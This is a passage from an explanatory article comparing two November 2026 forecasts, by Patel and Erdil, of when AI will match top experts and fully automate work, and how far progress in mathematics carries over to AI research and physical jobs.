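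This is probably the best single piece of evidence that gaps can close on tasks other than puzzles and proofs. Forecasters have to weigh incomplete and conflicting reports, and they may wait months to find out whether they were right. But forecasting is done entirely in text and eventually has a definite answer, so the result isn't evidence about physical tasks such as laundry. Neither team was clearly ahead, so the result also shows only that the AI systems caught up with the professionals.

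### Patel and Erdil on what comes next

Informed people interpret this record differently, as two forecasts from November 2026 show. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

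Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The two dates refer to different milestones. Patel's 2030 date is for AI matching experts, whereas full automation presumably includes the physical jobs that Erdil predicted in 2024 would be among the last to be automated. Since then, AI has progressed much further in mathematics than in plumbing, as Erdil's ordering implied. Someone could consistently believe that AI will match the best mathematicians and lawyers by 2030 and that robots will need another ten years to replace plumbers.

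They do disagree about how far progress in mathematics will carry over to other fields. AI research resembles mathematics in that a developer can measure whether a change improves a model. But the measurement may take weeks on thousands of expensive chips, while Lean can check most proofs quickly on ordinary computers. If the shortage of chips limits research more than the shortage of ideas does, brilliant AI researchers would speed it up less than Patel expects.

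Neither forecast supports the view that some tasks will always be harder for AI. In Erdil's median forecast, people keep an advantage at some jobs for about 14 more years, while in Patel's, experts keep one for about four. The first real check will come around the end of 2028, by which time AI should be as good as the best human AI researchers if Patel is right.
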